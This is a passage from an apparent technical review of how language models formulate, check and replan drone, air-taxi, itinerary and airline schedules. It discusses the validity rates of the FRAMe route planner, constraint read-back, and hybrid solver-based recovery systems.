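where $v_i$ is 1 if the ship visits place $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The user meant $k = 3$ and the model wrote $k = 1$. Both versions are well formed. With the wrong one, the solver sends the ship to whichever site gives the quickest voyage and can prove that no quicker plan exists.

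Suppose a hospital asks a drone to collect samples from clinics A, B and C. With the same error, the drone visits only one clinic and returns. A check against safety rules would not reveal the mistake, because the plan meets every limit on battery, airspace and time, and does so more easily than the correct plan would.

*OptArgus* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in problems formulated by language models, describes the same kind of failure in business planning, where a rule that something "must be continuous" can become a rule that the total amount must be sufficient. If an air taxi needs a pad for ten minutes without a break, a schedule with two separate five-minute slots would satisfy the second rule but not the first.

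Such errors are hard to spot because, as *VeriSimpl* (2026) points out, correct and incorrect formulations can look very similar. They also seem to be common. In the tests reported in *NLData2Opt* (2026), consistently fewer generated problems reached the right answer than ran without an error message. The same kind of error can occur in BlueSky commands. If the model drops the minus sign from the longitude in the example above, the command is still valid, but the Boeing appears over Kazakhstan instead of eastern Canada.

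Errors can also come from the people who set up the problem, even when the language model reads the request correctly. In the third NeLV demonstration, a flight from New York to Los Angeles with refuelling stops, the parser recognised both cities. But the researchers assumed a cruising altitude of about 30,000 feet and considered restricted airspace only between 15,000 and 40,000 feet, although they give the drone's maximum altitude as 4,000 metres, or about 13,000 feet. The planner therefore avoided restricted airspace that the drone can't reach, without checking for restrictions at the altitudes where it can fly. The researchers also allowed legs of up to 876 km, the distance the drone can cover on a full tank, although they estimate that take-off and landing use about an eighth of the fuel.

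### Missing, vague and conflicting wishes

Filling a gap in a request with a default works well if the user sees the default, as the pilot did with the single drone. An invented heading in a long command is much easier to overlook.

A vague wish, such as avoiding turbulence, must be turned into a number before a solver can use it. Yuan and colleagues note that "I am in a hurry" could mean a weight on distance anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. In their tests, the models could roughly identify whether a user cared more about speed or quality, but not by how much. The models also misread some phrasing. When one user asked the system to quickly find a route, the model treated this as a request for a fast route. When a user mentioned the supermarket before the library, some models added a requirement to visit the supermarket first. Users who noticed such errors could correct them in a follow-up message.

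Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Autonomous Drone Navigation using LLMs Deployed in Edge-Cloud Computing*, had GPT-4 and other models of that time edit a map that the A* planner would then use to route a drone. One instruction was to avoid the area within two squares of a school during its break. The school occupied the squares from (6, 9) to (8, 11), so the closed area should run from (4, 7) to (10, 13). Some of the smaller models returned the map in the wrong format. That error is fairly harmless, because the planner can't read the map and somebody will notice. A map in the right format with the margin on only one side of the school would be worse, because A* could route the drone past the children on the other side. Another instruction mentioned a flock of birds to the left of the school but not its size, so the model had to decide how much space to close.

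Sometimes every part of a request is clear, but no plan can satisfy them all. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, developed a way to repair such requests and tested it in simulation and on real drones. A language model first translates the instruction into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, and an integer-programming solver looks for a flight path. If no path exists, the solver identifies a small group of constraints that can't all be met. The language model then chooses whether to relax a time limit or a condition of the task, such as how close the drone must get to its target, but it may never relax a safety constraint.

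When a request can't be met in full, a model can use the wording to judge which requirement is flexible, rather than always making the smallest numerical change. Suppose a drone must photograph a crack from within five metres by four o'clock. Allowing eight metres might be the smaller change, but the photograph would be useless, while nobody would mind if it arrived at five past four. The model's choice is still a guess about what the user wants, so asking the user would be better if there is time.

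### Reading the constraints back

A planner can translate its formal constraints back into ordinary sentences, which the user accepts or corrects before the solver starts. Pilots similarly repeat a controller's clearance aloud so that the controller can catch a misunderstanding.

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, provide the best evidence that this works. They had seven language models translate 500 requirements written by experts into signal temporal logic. Strong models got about 89% right at the first attempt and between 98.0% and 99.2% after read-back and correction. In one example, a user wanted a projector's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, and the model produced the first of these two formulas:

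$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,300]}\,\text{closed} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}_{[0,300]}\,\text{closed}$$

The first formula requires the blind to be closed at some moment in the next 300 seconds, and the second requires it to be closed throughout. The user objected to a read-back that the blind would be closed "at some point", and the model switched to the second formula. If the same error were made for a drone told to stay out of closed airspace for five minutes, the drone could satisfy the formula by being outside it for one second.

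Read-back, which explains the formula in plain language, can be more accurate than the original translation of the request into a formula, because the formula already contains every number, time and condition. In tests, the explanations agreed with expert judgement in 99.5% of cases. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced the specific corrections with an instruction to try again. Read-back also did little for very weak models, and the smallest improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%.

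Ye and Yin caution that a user's acceptance doesn't prove a formula correct, and other research supports this caution. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal constraints would keep a simulated player safe and let it complete its task. They were right only 45% of the time on average, and they tended to approve invalid constraints. Judging whether a set of formal constraints is sufficient is harder than judging whether a sentence matches one's own wish. But a tired traveller asked to confirm a list of sentences may well show the same bias towards approval.

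Software should therefore generate the read-back from the constraints alone, because a model that also sees the original request might repeat it and hide an error in the constraints. The read-back should also mark assumed values, such as the ten extra minutes at each change of vehicle for the traveller whose mother walks slowly. If the model had dropped that traveller's wish for smooth air, the read-back would be one line shorter, and people easily overlook omissions. Showing each phrase of the request next to the constraint it produced would make the missing constraint visible.

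A traveller can confirm an arrival time but not whether a 25% battery reserve is enough or which airspace is closed. The operator should enter the reserve and airspace constraints from its own data, so that a misread request cannot change them.

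## How often are routes written by a language model valid?

Yuan and colleagues limited the language model to interpreting requests because they thought current models couldn't yet plan routes. In *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent*, Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues (2026) had models write complete routes for an air taxi. A route counted as valid if it joined the right start and destination, stayed inside the permitted airspace and avoided no-fly zones. In the best set-up, 93.8% of the routes were valid. Software judged the routes on a map, and no aircraft flew them.

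The system, FRAMe, is the third from the same group. In the first, *Using Large Language Models to Automate Flight Planning Under Wind Hazards* (2024), the model received several candidate routes and selected the one that best fitted the operator's wishes. In the second, *Chain-of-Thought Flight Planner* (2025), the model had more freedom because it wrote the route itself. A model that picks from a list of valid routes may pick an unsuitable one, but a model that writes its own route may also produce an invalid one.

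### The planner, the memory and the coach

The operator supplies a map file and a plain-language request, such as "Maximize clearance from hazardous polygons." The file contains the start, the destination, the limits of the permitted airspace and the corners of each no-fly zone. Software converts the map into text, and the language model replies with a list of waypoints and a short explanation. The prompt instructs the model to identify the zones, write waypoints around them, check that no leg crosses a zone, and move waypoints where one does. In the 2025 system, the researchers found that such instructions were most effective without a worked example.

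The memory contains past plans. Software first looks for plans with exactly the same start, destination, airspace and zones, and then ranks them by how closely the earlier wish resembles the new one. To compare two wishes, an embedding model turns each into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{e}_p$ for the new wish and $\mathbf{e}_h$ for the old one, and the software computes

$$d = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{e}_p \cdot \mathbf{e}_h}{\|\mathbf{e}_p\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_h\|}.$$

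A distance near zero means that the wishes are similar. The two closest plans go into the prompt.

The researchers call the reviewer the coach. Conventional geometric software first checks whether the route is valid and draws it on a map. Then o4-mini, an OpenAI model that can read images, judges whether the route follows the operator's wish. The operator can add comments, and the whole record goes into the memory. The researchers prompt o4-mini to trust the geometric result over the picture and not to judge validity again. This division of work is sensible because the geometric check is exact, while no formula covers everything an operator might mean by "keep the path as simple as possible".

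### Results for Dallas–Fort Worth

The researchers tested FRAMe on invented no-fly zones around Dallas–Fort Worth. Easy scenarios had two zones, medium ones four and hard ones seven. Each scenario came with three wishes: minimise the distance, minimise the number of waypoints, and maximise the clearance from the zones. The percentages are consistent with 225 routes for each model and set-up, or 75 at each level of difficulty.

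| Planner | Valid, model alone | Valid, with memory and coach | Two zones | Four zones | Seven zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% | 93.8% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 96.0% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 88.9% | 93.3% | 92.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 55.6% | 52–60% | 52–60% | 52–60% |
| A* search | 100% | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The last three columns give results with memory and coach for the language models.)

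DeepSeek-R1 produced 14 invalid routes with the full system, 11 of them in scenarios with seven zones. The opposite held for o4-mini, which produced three invalid routes in scenarios with seven zones and eight in scenarios with two. Tabrizian and colleagues suggest that a richer layout helps o4-mini plan, but the numbers are so small that the difference could be chance.

GPT-5.4 did far worse than the three older models. The researchers attribute this to weaker instruction-following, but GPT-5.4 may simply have answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning. They call the other three the reasoning models and don't report the reasoning setting for GPT-5.4. The result is therefore poor evidence that newer models plan worse.

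The memory alone raised validity by about four percentage points for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For o3-mini, validity fell from 79.6% to 79.1%. The researchers explain that retrieval without validation brings up misleading past plans, but the fall was only one route out of 225.

The test also favoured the memory. Before it began, each planner attempted every scenario with a neutral wish, once with the coach and once without, and the software stored the valid routes. During the test, the prompt could therefore contain a valid route for exactly the same problem. In the researchers' hard example, the stored route had a single intermediate waypoint, and the new route only moved it about 600 metres north. A program that returned the stored route unchanged would have given a valid answer without using a language model.

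After a real disruption the zones are new, so a memory that requires an exact match would return no stored plan. The test also doesn't show whether matching by wishes works, because every stored plan had the same neutral wish.

### When a route fails the check

In the algorithm that Tabrizian and colleagues published, the planner writes a route, the coach reviews it, and the software stores the record and returns the route, whatever the result of the review. The researchers write that the coach "gates" validity, but no step in the algorithm withholds or rewrites an invalid route.

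This makes it hard to explain why the coach improved the results. The coach's review comes after the route is written, so it can't change that route, and the researchers had frozen the memory, so it couldn't improve later routes either. They mention "coach-driven revisions", so their code may send a failed route back for another attempt. If it does, part of the improvement may come from the second attempt itself.

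The full system ended with 14 invalid routes from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 from GPT-5.4, although the geometric check can detect all of them. An operational system should never pass such a route to an aircraft. It should tell the planner which leg crosses which zone and allow a few more attempts within a time limit. If these also fail, it should use a fallback plan, such as the A* route, which the software can compute at the start and which avoids every zone by construction. If A* finds no route even on a fine grid, there probably isn't one, and the system should tell the operator that instead of proposing another route.

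In the researchers' example of a failed route, which has four zones, o4-mini placed a waypoint 1.1 km south of one zone's south-western corner, and its explanation described the route as clear of all four. But the next leg immediately turns north-east and, by the printed coordinates, runs through that zone for about 17 km. A second waypoint south of the zone's other southern corner would repair the route. Feedback to the planner needs to identify the leg at fault, which a bare instruction to try again would not do. Specific corrections also mattered in Ye and Yin's tests of read-back.

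Some tests now include such refusals. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), a safety layer can refuse commands before they reach the drone's autopilot software. One mission is to fly to the nearest hospital and, if the safety layer refuses the destination as out of range, to look for a closer one. Another is to fly to a point 50 km away and report once the drone is on its way, where the correct response is presumably to report that the drone is not on its way.

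### What repeated attempts could achieve

Suppose that each attempt produces a valid route with probability $p$, that the attempts are independent, and that the checker makes no mistakes. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is then

$$(1-p)^k.$$

On these assumptions, even GPT-5.4, with 55.6% valid routes, would fail five times in a row in only 1.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 would fail twice in a row in about 0.4%. A mediocre planner with a good checker would therefore become quite reliable within a few attempts.

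The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same model tackles the same map each time. DeepSeek-R1 failed in 1.3% of scenarios with two zones, 2.7% with four and 14.7% with seven. If attempts are independent only within each level of difficulty, the chance of two failures is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(0.013^2 + 0.027^2 + 0.147^2\right) \approx 0.0075,$$

or about 0.75%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Some of the maps with seven zones are surely harder than others, which would raise it further. In the worst case, the 14 failures are all on problems that DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong every time, and 6.2% of requests would remain unsolved after any number of attempts. The researchers could find out by running the failed scenarios twenty times each. Until someone does, switching to a solver after two or three failures seems wiser than a tenth attempt with the same model.

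Asking for more routes also helps only with faults that the checker can detect. If one in ten accepted routes needs more energy than the battery holds and the checker doesn't test for this, that share will stay about the same with more requests.

### Clearance and waypoints compared with A*

On average, the A* routes came within 1.9 km of a zone, while routes written by the language models alone stayed 3.9 to 5.0 km away. The models' routes had only four or five waypoints, compared with 18 for A*, but were up to about 7 km longer than the A* average of 190 km. Tabrizian and colleagues conclude that FRAMe follows the operator's preferences and that A* does not take them into account.

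But A* was set to find only a short route, which tends to pass close to the corners of zones. If an engineer enlarges every zone by 5 km before the search, any route that A* finds will stay at least 5 km from the original zones. The many waypoints come from the grid on which A* searches, and a simple program can remove those that aren't needed to get round a zone. The comparison therefore shows that language models respond to a preference that the solver wasn't given, but it doesn't show that a solver couldn't have satisfied that preference.

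The three wishes were known in advance, so a menu with three options would have worked as well as a sentence. A language model should be more useful for a wish that nobody anticipated, such as "stay west of the stadium until the match is over". The coach is meant to judge instructions about directions and places, but the measured tests included no such instructions.

The averages also cover only valid routes. GPT-5.4's valid routes were almost as short as those of A*, but nearly two-thirds of the routes it wrote without help were invalid and were left out. The scenarios it got right were probably the easier ones, perhaps those in which a nearly straight line was clear.

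The same selection makes it hard to tell how well the full system follows the operator's wishes. When the operator asked for clearance, o4-mini's average clearance rose from 5.6 km alone to 6.1 km with memory and coach, while o3-mini's fell from 5.9 to 4.5 km. The researchers suspect that o3-mini's revisions favoured validity over clearance. The full system may also have produced valid routes in more of the difficult scenarios, where the gaps between zones are narrow, which would lower the average. When the operator asked for few waypoints, o3-mini showed the clearest improvement, from 4.1 to 3.6. Asking for a short route made hardly any difference because all the models' routes were already close to the minimum length.

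### The "maximize clearance" route

Tabrizian and colleagues give the coordinates of an easy scenario in which the operator asked for maximum clearance. The flight starts at 33.149° N, 97.966° W, west of the two zones, and ends at 32.826° N, 96.255° W, east of them. The planner's route goes due north to 33.45° N, due east along the northern edge of the permitted airspace, and due south to the destination.

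One degree of latitude is about 111.2 km, and one degree of longitude is that figure times the cosine of the latitude. The three legs are therefore about 33.5, 158.8 and 69.4 km long, or 262 km in total. A straight line from start to destination, which passes between the two zones, measures

$$\sqrt{35.9^2 + 159.6^2} \approx 164 \text{ km}.$$

| Route | Length | Smallest distance from a zone |
|---|---|---|
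| Straight line between the zones | 164 km | 7.2 km |
| FRAMe's accepted route | 262 km | 16.2 km |
| Northern route with its corners cut | 213 km | 16.2 km |

The third route has intermediate waypoints at 33.45° N, 97.21° W and 33.45° N, 96.57° W. It has the same number of waypoints as the accepted route and comes no closer to either zone, but it is 49 km shorter.

The coach rated the accepted route as strongly aligned with the wish. That is fair on a literal reading, because the operator asked for clearance and didn't mention length. The coach is instructed to consider detours only when the operator has expressed no meaningful preference. A human dispatcher would probably have asked whether nine more kilometres of clearance justified 98 more kilometres of flying. The planner and the image reviewer were also the same model, o4-mini, and the researchers acknowledge that such reviewers may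 favour their own output.

If the aircraft could fly 200 km on a full charge, the straight route would leave enough charge for another 36 km. The accepted route would drain the battery 62 km short of the destination, but it would still pass the check.

### From a valid route to a safe one

Tabrizian and colleagues state that FRAMe doesn't model energy, other traffic or vehicle dynamics, and that all three are critical for safety. The routes are lists of latitudes and longitudes without times or altitudes, so nobody can check them for conflicts with other flights. Two air taxis could receive the same route in opposite directions at the same moment, and both routes would be valid.

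The turns matter too. The prompt advises against sharp angles, but the check doesn't measure them, and the clearance route has two right-angle turns. The first is about 1.7 km from the northern edge of the permitted airspace. If an aircraft starts to turn only when it reaches the waypoint, it overshoots by its turning radius,

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $\theta$ the angle of bank. At 240 km/h and a gentle bank of 15 degrees, the radius is about 1.7 km, so the turn would use up all the space there is. A wind from the south would push the aircraft across the boundary.

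In the hard example, the margin is much smaller still. The instructions forbid waypoints on the border, but the check requires only that they not be outside the airspace. The intermediate waypoint of the accepted route is at 33.4654° N, and the printed limit of the airspace is 33.465°. Even allowing for rounding, the waypoint can't be more than about 20 metres inside.

The check also tests whether the waypoints are inside the permitted airspace, not whether the legs between them are. This is enough for the rectangular airspace in these tests, because a straight line between two points in a rectangle stays inside it. In an L-shaped airspace, a leg could cut across the missing corner and the route would still pass the check.

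Most of these gaps could be closed with conventional software. The George Washington University laboratory has published earlier work on whether an air taxi's battery holds enough energy for a flight, and a program of that kind could be added to the check. Leaving the physics to the language model looks much less promising. For *PilotBench* (2026), researchers had 41 language models predict an aircraft's next position and attitude from its recent track. The predictions were worst in the climb, and some contradicted basic flight logic. One small model kept to the required format but gave valid values in only 0.7% of cases. The researchers suggest that language models handle the intent of a flight and that specialised programs handle the physics.

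### Static zones and other tests

Simulation is good enough to check whether FRAMe's routes cross fixed zones. The geometry is the same in the air, so flying the routes would reveal little more. But real hazards move, and their edges are uncertain. If a zone stands for a storm that drifts towards the straight route at 40 km/h, the storm covers the 7.2 km clearance in eleven minutes, while the flight takes about forty minutes at 240 km/h. Tests with static zones can't show whether a planner allows for this movement.

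Tabrizian and colleagues have built a web interface that connects FRAMe to the ground-control software of small drones, and they plan flight tests with one. In real flights so far, language models have had a smaller task in the planning. In *LMPath* (2026), a drone searched for a car, first in the parking lot and then in the surrounding field. *LMPath* used GPT-4o-mini as the language model, image-recognition software to mark areas on satellite pictures, and an integer-programming solver to compute the path. The flights succeeded, but they were demonstrations over areas of a few hundred metres and don't provide a failure rate.

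*KinoUAV* (October 2026) includes the drone's dynamics, which FRAMe leaves out. A model that reads both images and text chooses waypoints, and a separate controller flies the drone to them. Before training on the task, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL completed 3.7% of the flights and collided in 32.8%. After training, it completed 89.3% and collided in 6.0%. These figures come from the test set labelled "seen", so results may be worse in surroundings unlike those in the training data.

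*MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) contains 1,500 tasks for groups of drones and 9,396 automatic checks that are hidden from the planner. Unlike FRAMe, the planner doesn't receive a complete map at the start and has to use the platform's tools to find out what is going on.

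## How well do language models replan after a disruption?

FRAMe planned its routes from scratch. After a disruption, people have already begun to act on an existing plan, so the new plan should be valid and keep whatever still works. In the most direct comparison so far, which used travel bookings, language models working with a solver handled 84% to 97% of cases correctly, depending on the model and the number of disruptions. A program without a language model did about as well. There appear to be no published tests of a language model replanning an airline's schedule or an air-taxi fleet.

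### Three ways to change a trip

Suppose a patient has a 10:00 appointment at a clinic. She plans to take a car to the North vertiport by 9:15, an air taxi that leaves at 9:25 and lands at the Harbour vertiport at 9:40, and a second car that reaches the clinic at 9:55. She has also booked a noon flight home from Harbour. At 9:10, while she is still in the first car, Harbour closes for the day.

| Response | New plan | What it keeps | Main risk |
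|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning: solve the whole trip again | The car drives her all the way to the clinic by 9:58, and she takes a train home | Only what the new plan happens to share with the old one | It discards bookings that still worked |
| Plan repair: replace the failed part and whatever depends on it | She flies to the Station vertiport, the second car meets her there, and the flight home leaves from there too | The first car, the air taxi and the appointment | The repair may spread to more and more of the trip and take a long time |
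| Local edit: change only the failed entry | She flies to Station instead of Harbour | Everything else | The second car waits at Harbour, and so does the flight home |

Full replanning gives the planner the most options, which helps when little of the old plan still works. But each discarded booking affects someone else, such as a vertiport manager who has kept a pad free. A local edit disturbs the fewest people but is the easiest to get wrong, because the planner has to notice by itself any other bookings that depend on the one it changed.

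### A comparison on disrupted itineraries

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared one system of each kind on trips made up of flights, hotels and attractions. (This is a different Yuan from the one behind NeLV.)

The full replanner calls a language model once to turn the traveller's request into structured requirements. Z3, a solver for logical and numerical conditions, then looks for a complete new trip. The repair program, IPyHOPPER, arranges the accepted trip as a tree, with the whole trip at the top and single bookings at the bottom. When a booking fails, the program replans the branch just above, and if that doesn't help, it moves up to a larger branch. It contains no language model. In the local editor, which the researchers adapted from an earlier system called iTIMO, a language model adds, replaces or deletes items directly. The editor gets one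 more round of planning than there are disruptions.

In 500 cases, a single flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In 125 of these, the traveller's requirements conflicted with the hotels still available, so the right answer was that no plan existed. Another 200 cases had two or three simultaneous disruptions, and all had a solution. The table gives ranges for the two systems that contain a language model because the researchers ran them with Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

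| | Full replanning | Plan repair | Local edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, single disruption | 85–97% | 97% | 67–89% |
| Correct, two or three disruptions | 84–93% | 89% | 67–76% |
| Average changes, single | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average changes, two or three | 9.0 | 2.2 | 2.1–2.2 |
| Original plan kept, single | 65% | 93% | 92–93% |
| Original plan kept, two or three | 57% | 87% | 86–87% |
| Average time, single | 3–5 s | 2 s | 8–14 s |
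| Average time, two or three | 5–6 s | 20 s | 13–32 s |

(The figures for changes and for the share of the plan kept cover only successful repairs.)

Yuan and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best on every measure. With one disruption, the full replanner with Gemini succeeded in 485 cases and IPyHOPPER in 484. With several disruptions, the replanner succeeded somewhat more often but changed much more of the trip.

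The large number of changes is not an unavoidable price of full replanning. Z3 had no instruction to stay close to the old trip $P$. Among all the valid trips $\mathcal{F}$, a solver could look for

$$P^* \in \arg\min_{X \in \mathcal{F}} d(P, X),$$

where $d$ counts the changes. Yuan and colleagues give this formula as the ideal, but none of the three systems is built to guarantee it. A full replanner with this objective might keep as much of the trip as IPyHOPPER does, probably at the cost of a longer search.

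All versions of the full replanner used the same solver program, so the gap between Gemini's 93% and Qwen's 84% on several disruptions presumably reflects how well each model interpreted the request. The same step may explain why the DeepSeek version recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible cases. If the model does not record that the traveller insists on a certain hotel, the solver will book another.

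IPyHOPPER's average of 20 seconds is high mainly because it reached its 300-second limit and failed in 12 of the 200 cases. The other 188 took about 2.4 seconds on average. An operator could therefore stop it after about ten seconds and switch to another method, probably without losing many successes.

The local editor was the only system in which a language model chose the changes itself, and it had the lowest success rates on trips with several disruptions. With Gemini, it repaired 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had also lost an attraction. These were different trips, so the extra disruption may not account for the whole difference. For a single disruption, the local editor processed around 20,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with about 1,000 for the full replanner, even though most of its edits only swapped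 one booking.

The three systems also had different time limits, available options and feedback, so the comparison is better evidence about these particular programs than about replanning, repair and editing in general.

*TraveLLM* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well three models could route passengers around closed or dangerous subway stations in nine scenarios. GPT-4 gave a connected route in seven of them, Claude 3 Opus in five and Gemini Pro in one. In one scenario, the usual route was still usable after an attack, and GPT-4 correctly recommended it. But a second model, which only had to summarise the route, misread it as unsafe and proposed another.

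### ALAS and its record of the plan

The patient in the example was already in a car when her vertiport closed. A planner needs this information, but a language model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to send it again each time. As the text sent to the model grows, models lose track of facts in it. *ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025) therefore stores the state of the plan outside the model, in a record of what has happened, which tasks depend on which, and what the system has already done to fix earlier problems.

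From a description of the task, a language model generates a program, or agent, for each role, such as a driver or a machine. Each agent has a partner that handles its failures. A separate validator checks the workflow, so the model that wrote it doesn't approve its own work. After a disruption, the system tries local fixes first:

1. The affected agent tries its task again, reverses it or delays it.
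2. It alerts the agents whose tasks depend on the delayed one, and they delay theirs.
3. Agents reorder their queues where this saves more time than it costs to move work already under way.
4. If no affordable repair exists, the system stops.

Chang and Gerng call this local compensation. In their example, a factory with five jobs and three machines needs 19 units of time without disruptions. One machine then breaks down for three units. Delaying the affected tasks lengthens the schedule to 26 units, and reordering the queues shortens it to 22.

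The record matters in a planning problem about a family reunion, where everyone must be home for dinner at six and, at noon, the father's flight is delayed until four. ALAS sent the brother, who was already driving up from New York, straight to the airport instead of home first. It found a workable schedule in all ten runs. Of the language models working alone, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in seven of ten, for instance by collecting the grandmother too late.

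In a ride-sharing test with four passengers bound for an airport, one passenger cancelled and a new one appeared. ALAS again replanned successfully every time, while the models alone lost track of where the cars were or assigned the same passenger twice. But the original problem, before the disruption, is small enough to solve by hand. The cars at A and C each drive 10 km to collect a second passenger, at B and D respectively, then drive 33 and 34 km to the airport, a total of 87 km. A simple solver would have found this route every time, whereas ALAS averaged 95.1 km over ten runs and the other models averaged 118.9 km.

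ALAS had other help that the lone models lacked, including the validator and an agent that added realistic allowances, such as time to collect luggage. Chang and Gerng don't test the record separately in these trials, so it's unclear how much it contributed to the improvement.

The largest tests used standard factory-scheduling problems. On one set without disruptions, ALAS came within 0.86% of the reference solutions on average, while competing methods had gaps of 15% to 34%. On another set with 20 random machine failures, its gap was 19.8%, still the smallest. The competitors were simple priority rules, genetic programming, reinforcement learning and another system based on language models. They did not include constraint programming or tabu search, which Chang and Gerng describe as consistently better than language models on static problems, so the results don't show that ALAS can compete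 with a good solver. Chang and Gerng have not tried ALAS in a real factory, and they acknowledge that the agents' generated code may need human supervision in high-risk uses.

### How airlines recover with solvers

Airlines have a harder version of the patient's problem because hundreds of their flights share aircraft and crews. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, 2025) presents AIRS, a solver-based system for this problem that contains no language model.

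AIRS represents the schedule as a time-space network. Each point is an airport at a certain time, and each link is something an aircraft or crew can do from there, such as fly, wait on the ground or undergo maintenance. For every flight $f$ there is a set of options $O_f$. One option might be to leave forty minutes late with another crew, and another to cancel. The solver picks the cheapest combination,

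$$\min \sum_{o} c_o x_o \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{o \in O_f} x_o = 1 \;\text{ for every flight } f,$$

where $x_o$ is 1 if it chooses option $o$ and 0 if it doesn't. The cost $c_o$ covers minutes of delay, cancellations, missed maintenance and, where the airline asks for it, unused airport slots. Further constraints ensure that

- an aircraft or crew leaves only from an airport where it has arrived
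- no crew exceeds its limit on flying time
- no slot receives more flights than it can take
- a flight with several legs operates in full or not at all.

Everything before a moment called Current Time is fixed. Changes take effect only from a slightly later moment, Recovery Start, because the airline needs time to pass on the instructions.

AIRS can skip an aircraft's maintenance slot for a high penalty, because a strict requirement could leave the solver with no solution on a badly disrupted day. The aircraft then can't fly again in that plan. In *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* (2026), by contrast, every route must include the aircraft's required maintenance. Its solver can also speed up flights to recover time, and it counts the cost of the extra fuel.

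Rodrigues and colleagues tested AIRS on five problems about the size of a real airline's day, each with 608 flights, 85 aircraft and between 41 and 107 disrupted flights. AIRS found a feasible schedule for all five. A round of planning for aircraft and crews took 34 to 54 seconds, and the researchers say the first round already gives a feasible schedule. The full runs lasted a little over nine minutes because the researchers had aimed for about ten. For four of those minutes, a genetic algorithm adjusted the schedule for passengers, which cut the estimated cost by 12% to 52%. A toy problem with three aircraft and 14 flights took about ten seconds.

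Rodrigues and colleagues also claim lower costs than manual recovery, but their figures only compare AIRS's schedules before and after the passenger step. Better evidence of practical value comes from Swiss International Air Lines, where staff use a different solver-based system every day. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system plans for aircraft, crews and passengers together and has saved 12 million euros. The researchers work for Google and the airlines, so these are the developers' own figures. A major part of the savings comes from putting fuel-efficient aircraft on suitable flights, which has little to do with disruptions.

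The Swiss system produces an acceptable plan within minutes of a disruption, because even a perfect plan is useless once the flight has left. A second solver then improves the next day's schedule overnight, when most aircraft are on the ground or on predictable long flights.

### Language models in aviation recovery

The closest aviation test is *Disturbance-Aware Closed-Loop Rescheduling for Airport Ground Operations Via LLM-Enhanced Decision Support* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to turn free-text reports of problems in ground operations into structured data. A conventional scheduling method then made the new plan without changing unaffected tasks. In simulation, it resolved the conflicts and produced stable schedules. The language model only interpreted the reports, so the result is little evidence of how well one would replan by itself, but it gives some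 support to using one to prepare a scheduler's input.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained a language model to produce conflict-free landing sequences and measured total delay and the rate of conflicts. The task covers only the order of arrivals and leaves out the crews, connections and maintenance that make airline recovery difficult.

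Research on assigning aircraft in air-taxi fleets has mostly used methods other than language models. *Fleet Size and Spill for UAM Operation under Uncertain Demand* (2024) lists matching algorithms, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms.

### GPT-4 on a flying drone

In at least one early demonstration in the air, *REAL* (Tagliabue, Kondo and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to a small multirotor drone that tracked its position with a motion-capture system. The drone's software sent GPT-4 a short list of problems, such as flying too low. GPT-4 replied with actions from a fixed menu, including more thrust, a change to the controller's settings and an emergency landing. A conventional controller kept the drone flying in the meantime.

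In one test, the researchers gave the controller the wrong weight for the drone. GPT-4 repeatedly commanded more thrust and reduced the altitude error to within 30 cm, or within 10 cm when it could also change the controller's settings. A standard controller with a term for accumulated error could also have corrected this, but the researchers didn't compare one with GPT-4.

In another test, they pulled the drone from side to side with a rope. GPT-4 chose an emergency landing, although its instructions had never mentioned oscillations. Responding to unforeseen events in this way makes language models attractive, but the software's message had described the oscillations as "DANGEROUS", and the instructions already encouraged GPT-4 to land if problems persisted. It was less inclined to land without that encouragement, and tended to land at once when the instructions used "MUST" in capitals.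 An operator would not want the decision to abandon a flight to depend on such details of wording.

GPT-4 answered once every one to ten seconds. In one log, the drone was 44 cm off to the side at one query and 118 cm off at the next, five and a half seconds later. The drone was flying at only 0.25 metres per second. An air taxi at 240 km/h would cover about 370 metres in those five and a half seconds.

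Later research has largely stopped using language models for steering. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) describes a shift from navigating a single drone to assigning and coordinating whole fleets. In this work, the models interpret missions, call solvers, criticise candidate plans and explain decisions to operators. These tasks suit a slow but flexible planner much better than steering does.

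### From bookings to aircraft in flight

The itinerary comparison presented all the disruptions at once, before the traveller had completed any part of the trip. A traveller can still cancel a hotel at that point, and a factory can set aside a half-finished part. ALAS can return to an earlier state in its records, but doing so doesn't restore the battery charge an aircraft has already used.

During a flight, options also expire while the planner is working. Suppose an air taxi takes off with 60% charge, must land with at least 25% and uses 3% a minute. After $t$ minutes, it can still return to its starting point if

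$$2t \times 3 \le 60 - 25,$$

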